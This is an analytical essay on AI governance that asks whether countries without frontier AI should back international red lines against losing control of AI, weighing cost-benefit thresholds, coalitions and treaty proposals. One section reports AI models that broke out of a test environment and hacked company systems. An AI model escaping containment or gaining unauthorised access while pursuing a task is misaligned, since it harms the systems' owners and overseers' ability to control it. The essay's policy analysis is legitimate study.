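AI makes fair terms easier in one respect. A country that wants nuclear power at home needs reactors and fuel, but it can use a foreign AI model over the internet without holding the weights. Article V of the NPT is a precedent for sharing benefits while keeping control of the dangerous technology. It promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs. The promise was never fulfilled because such explosions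 never proved practical. AI models are already useful, so a similar clause could greatly benefit latecomers if it also stopped the model owner's government from cutting off countries that obeyed the treaty.

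## Whether countries without frontier AI share the risk of losing control of it

Supporters of red lines have an answer for latecomers who fear losing out. If an AI system escaped human control in California or Beijing, people in Nairobi could suffer too, although their government had no part in building it. A latecomer should therefore welcome a ban on such systems, even if it would never have built one. The argument has four premises:

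1. A loss of control would harm countries that had nothing to do with it.
2. A latecomer cannot prevent it alone.
3. A prohibition that every state accepted would make it less likely.
4. The added safety is worth more to the latecomer than what the prohibition takes away.

### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

The best evidence that a failure in one laboratory can hurt outsiders comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well a new research model could hack, according to its technical report on the incident. It ran this model and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that should have had no internet connection, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI calls these actions unintended and attributes them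 to the models' attempts to solve the test.

Hugging Face announced the attack about a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the breach "end to end" but didn't identify the source. For several days, a foreign government that read the news knew an AI system had attacked a company but not where the system came from.

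OpenAI had not released the research model, which did much of the hacking. Refusing to buy American AI doesn't protect a country from a model that an American company is testing on its own servers. A red line on release or deployment wouldn't have applied to the research model.

The incident is weaker evidence that the risk crosses borders, because the models attacked another American company, Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. However, a border would not have stopped an attack over the internet. The incident also fell well short of a full loss of control, because OpenAI noticed the behaviour and could investigate and respond. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Even so, a system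 pursuing an ordinary task can do a lot of damage abroad.

OpenAI's report also argues that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is some reassurance about the products, but less about tests like this one, which companies run with some safeguards off.

We can't infer from one break-in how likely a catastrophe is, or whether every country would suffer equally. They would if people everywhere permanently lost control of AI. In a smaller catastrophe, a country with few computers has less to lose, but it also has fewer specialists to repair the damage. If an escaped agent disabled a payment network, a bank in London would probably recover sooner than one in Bridgetown.

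### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

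Burnham read two other passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and one of its members published the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors say that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, though how far it will go is highly uncertain. In the second, they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

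The institute tests frontier models and doesn't sell any, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's. But the directors said only that nobody has shown the safety methods will work on much stronger systems, not that they will fail. If an engineer said the same about a bridge, that would be a good reason not to open it, but we still wouldn't know how likely it was to collapse. The letter's "could" is compatible with a chance of 1 percent or 50 percent, and what a latecomer should do depends on which is closer.

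### How little one government can do

ABC News reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. British MPs still think their country is poorly protected. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps including legal access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on internal use and a "power to stop".

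Even if Parliament filled all of those gaps, it could not order a halt in California. Most latecomers are further from the laboratories and know less about what happens inside them. OpenAI's report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. No foreign government could have acted on those warning signs unless the company had disclosed them.

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, backed two remedies that a small state might write into its contracts. When asked by an interviewer, she agreed that a laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, according to a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026). She called the switch a necessary "condition of the sale".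 It would help if a purchased model misbehaved, but it would have done nothing about the research model in July, which nobody had bought. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, provided that Barbados could make a foreign company pay, but no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe.

So the second premise is true of nearly every latecomer. The third is less certain, because a prohibition doesn't by itself contain a model. OpenAI didn't intend its models to attack anyone, so it would have broken a red line on unauthorised hacking by accident. The red line would have helped only if fear of breaking it had led the company to contain its models better. A ban on developing such models would have been more likely to prevent the escape, but bans of that kind also prevent the most useful work.

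### Equal exposure and unequal interests

Even if a loss of control would hurt every country equally, countries can reasonably disagree about a ban, because they don't give up the same amount. Suppose that a loss of control would cost each state 1,000 units of welfare. If the race to build more powerful AI continues, the leader gains 100 and a latecomer gains 5. Suppose also that a ban removes all of the risk and all of these gains. A state is then better off with the ban if

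chance of losing control × 1,000 > what the state gains from the race

The leader's break-even risk is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 percent, and the latecomer's is 0.5 percent. At any risk between the two, the latecomer should want the ban and the leader should refuse it, although both expect the same harm.

But a latecomer may lose more from a ban than its slim chance of winning the race. Its government may be counting on models built in other countries to improve farming and teach children. If the growth that a ban would prevent is worth 60, the latecomer's threshold rises to 6 percent.

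| Chance of losing control | Expected cost to each state | Leader (gains 100) | Latecomer that gains 5 | Latecomer that gains 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 3 | Race | Race | Race |
| 3 percent | 30 | Race | Ban | Race |
| 8 percent | 80 | Race | Ban | Ban |
| 12 percent | 120 | Ban | Ban | Ban |

A minister whose threshold is 0.5 percent might sign because of the AI Security Institute's letter alone, but the letter isn't precise enough for a minister whose threshold is 6 percent to decide.

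The thresholds also depend on how well the ban works. If the ban removes only half of the risk, the thresholds double, to 20 percent for the leader and 1 or 12 percent for the latecomer. The wording matters as much, because a latecomer loses the 60 only if the ban covers the AI that would have produced the growth. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down would still allow farming advice and school software. Under a narrow red line, the latecomer's threshold may therefore stay near 0.5 percent, while a low ceiling on all training could raise it towards 6 percent.

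A latecomer can also lose if the leader keeps control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". (Anarchy here means only that no government stands above the states.) If the latecomer expects to lose 20 from being dominated, the race is worth 5 minus 20 to it, and it should want the ban even if there is no risk of losing control of the AI. But the leader hopes to be at the top of the hierarchy and doesn't share this fear, so this argument for the ban doesn't rest on a shared interest.

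The leader also ignores the gains and losses of everyone else. With one leader and twenty latecomers that gain 5 each, the race brings the group 200 in total and puts 21,000 at risk, so the group breaks even at a risk of slightly under 1 percent. The leader would keep racing at any risk up to 10 percent, because the latecomers would bear most of the harm.

In principle, the latecomers could pay the leader to stop. At a 3 percent risk, the leader expects to gain 70 by racing, while each latecomer expects to lose 25. If each of the twenty latecomers contributed 4, the leader would receive 80, which is 10 more than it expects from racing, and each latecomer would lose 4 instead of 25. But each latecomer would prefer that the other nineteen pay.

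Some researchers think leaders would have enough reason to stop without such a payment. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even for the states that might win it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to support the idea that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the paper's example, this happens when the risk passes 10 percent. The United States and China evidently don't think the risk is that high, or don't think a ban would hold.

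### Nearer dangers

The day before the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stood beside Mottley and lamented the collapse of that month's climate negotiations. He said Barbados and other small island states are among the countries that global warming harms most, according to another UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026). A government facing that harm may well regard losing control of AI as a rich country's worry.

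Many campaigners from poorer countries also have other priorities. In July, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the UN for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*). According to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), the Bahamian innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, warned that small islands will benefit little from access to AI if they lack the capacity to use and sustain it.

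A distant danger can be as large as a near one. A storm with a 50 percent chance of striking this decade and doing 20 units of damage has an expected loss of 10 units, the same as a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that does 1,000 units of damage. A poor country should base its spending on how much its own effort can change. If one unit spent on sea walls prevents 4 units of storm damage, while one unit spent on AI diplomacy lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which is worth 0.001 units to that country, it should build the sea walls.

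This is a strong objection to asking Barbados or Kenya to spend much on preventing a loss of control. It has little force against asking them to sign a narrow prohibition, because a country gives up almost nothing by signing if it wasn't going to build the forbidden system. The objection becomes stronger if the treaty also requires inspectors and laboratories that the country can't afford, in which case richer members would have to pay for them.

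Some precautions help against both near and distant dangers. Burnham told MPs that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. People used AI as a tool in those attacks, so they don't show a loss of control, but a country that can detect an intrusion and restore its systems is better prepared for either threat. The UN's scientific panel on AI makes a similar case for local testing, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A team that checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa isn't equipped to test whether a frontier model resists shutdown, but it would be a first step towards that capacity.

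### What governments without frontier AI asked for

Two documents from the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what these governments want. The first is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September call for mandatory testing initiated by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It also asks governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and to give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

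Leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal when Finland published it on 21 September, and 26 countries supported it four days later, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). This is fair evidence that the fear of losing control extends beyond countries with frontier laboratories. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but most of the others were rich, and none was among the world's poorest countries.

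The appeal's main demand is testing before deployment, and it doesn't ask for a prohibition. Such testing wouldn't have prevented the July escape, which happened during a test of this kind. If governments require more tests of dangerous abilities but not stronger containment, they could cause more such accidents.

The second document came out of the Bridgetown summit, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, and Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted all countries to be free to develop and try out AI. Taken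 literally, that would conflict with some capability lines.

Guterres proposed a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, along with help for countries that can't do this themselves. He said the aim was not to stop innovation. But when asked what people should take away from the summit, he said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken strictly, this would rule out building much more capable systems now, if the AI Security Institute is right that nobody has reliable evidence of their safety. Guterres probably didn't mean to go that far. The prohibition he clearly supported was on autonomous weapons.

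Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport ministry came away from Bridgetown with the message that AI should be well governed and its benefits shared more evenly. That is a reasonable summary of both documents. Their supporters want both control and access, but have said little about which they would give up if they had to choose. Many governments have barely joined the discussion. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in one before.

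### A coalition of middle powers

The arithmetic of the twenty latecomers suggests that they should act together. Under one plan, middle powers (countries with some economic weight but no leading AI companies) would agree among themselves to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Its designers think these countries will otherwise fall back on a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country that can neither win the race nor stop it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. The ally is also betting that the superpower will keep control of the AI it builds, but has almost no influence over whether that happens.

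Under the plan, the agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people. Members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and purchases of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. They would all impose these penalties at once, so that the outsider couldn't easily retaliate against just one of them. In the most extreme cases, the plan would let members treat such research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The designers hope that each superpower would eventually join because it feared that its rival might join first and help to isolate it.

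The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts instead with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would work toward the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Smaller countries would not have to confront the superpowers, but they would have to wait for the two governments with the most to lose from a ban to act.

The twenty countries that first signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal are some way short of the thresholds. They produce roughly 15 percent of the world's output and have about 6 percent of its people. Adding India would take them past the population threshold and leave them slightly short on output, but India didn't sign. Also, a leader's support for safety tests isn't an agreement to boycott the United States.

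The MIRI Technical Governance Team, at the institute for which Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands, which signed the appeal, is home to ASML, which makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. Taiwan has the most important chip factories. So the premise that latecomers can't prevent a loss of control is true of each country alone but less clearly true of a group. But only a handful of rich places have this leverage, so Kenya would have to rely on the Dutch, and Taiwan itself depends on American support against China.

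The United States could also offer one member a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs until the coalition broke up. Heavy penalties for leaving would make this harder but would discourage countries from joining. If American retaliation imposed a loss of 40 on a latecomer in the earlier example, its threshold would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Economic pressure would also stop working once a superpower believed it was close to winning, and military threats could start the kind of war the coalition was supposed to prevent.

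French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed using the same leverage, access to customers, for a much milder aim than stopping superintelligence. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of November's Paris Call before they can sell in a country's market.

### Bargaining for access instead

Other analysts think middle powers should use their leverage to get AI rather than to stop it. Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and their government to become overwhelmingly powerful. It advises countries like Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. They could host data centres, invest in the AI companies and credibly threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington shut them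 out. This strategy is close to the Vassal's Wager, except that the countries would have a contract and could retaliate if the United States broke it.

Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but expects that Washington might refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control is low. In the example, pausing leaves the leader worse off at any risk below 10 percent. As a fallback, Forethought suggests that middle powers demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush other countries. It concedes that a truly binding version would require the United States to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which might seem insane to Americans. Such a handover would also make little sense as a remedy for anyone who fears losing control of AI.

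Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, also wants middle powers to negotiate for chips and models, and complains that most of them don't yet see how much they need these deals. Leicht cites the United Arab Emirates as an exception because it used its money and energy supplies to persuade Washington to loosen limits on chip exports. Leicht warns that countries that miss out may try to slow AI down, perhaps with export controls on ASML's machines, and calls this a desperation move.

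Access to frontier AI doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of it, and can weaken a country's interest in preventing that loss. If a latecomer negotiates good terms, its gain from the race might rise from 5 to 60, and the risk at which it would favour a ban would then rise from 0.5 to 6 percent. A government that fears being shut out, as Pakistan's seems to from its warning about gatekeeping, could reasonably accept such a deal, but its access would still depend on the seller keeping control of its own systems.

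In practice, governments are pursuing both. The Emirates signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. Norway, which helped write it, has made frontier AI safety its main priority for chairing Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, while the region's ministers also worry about relying on too few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In November, Norway and Britain agreed to cooperate on computing power and defence as well as AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

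These aims are compatible if the red line is narrow, because a country can ask for both better access to permitted models and a ban on models that nobody can shut down. They conflict if the red line is a low ceiling on all training. The Dutch would then have to decide whether to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines until the Americans shared their best models or until the Americans stopped making such models.
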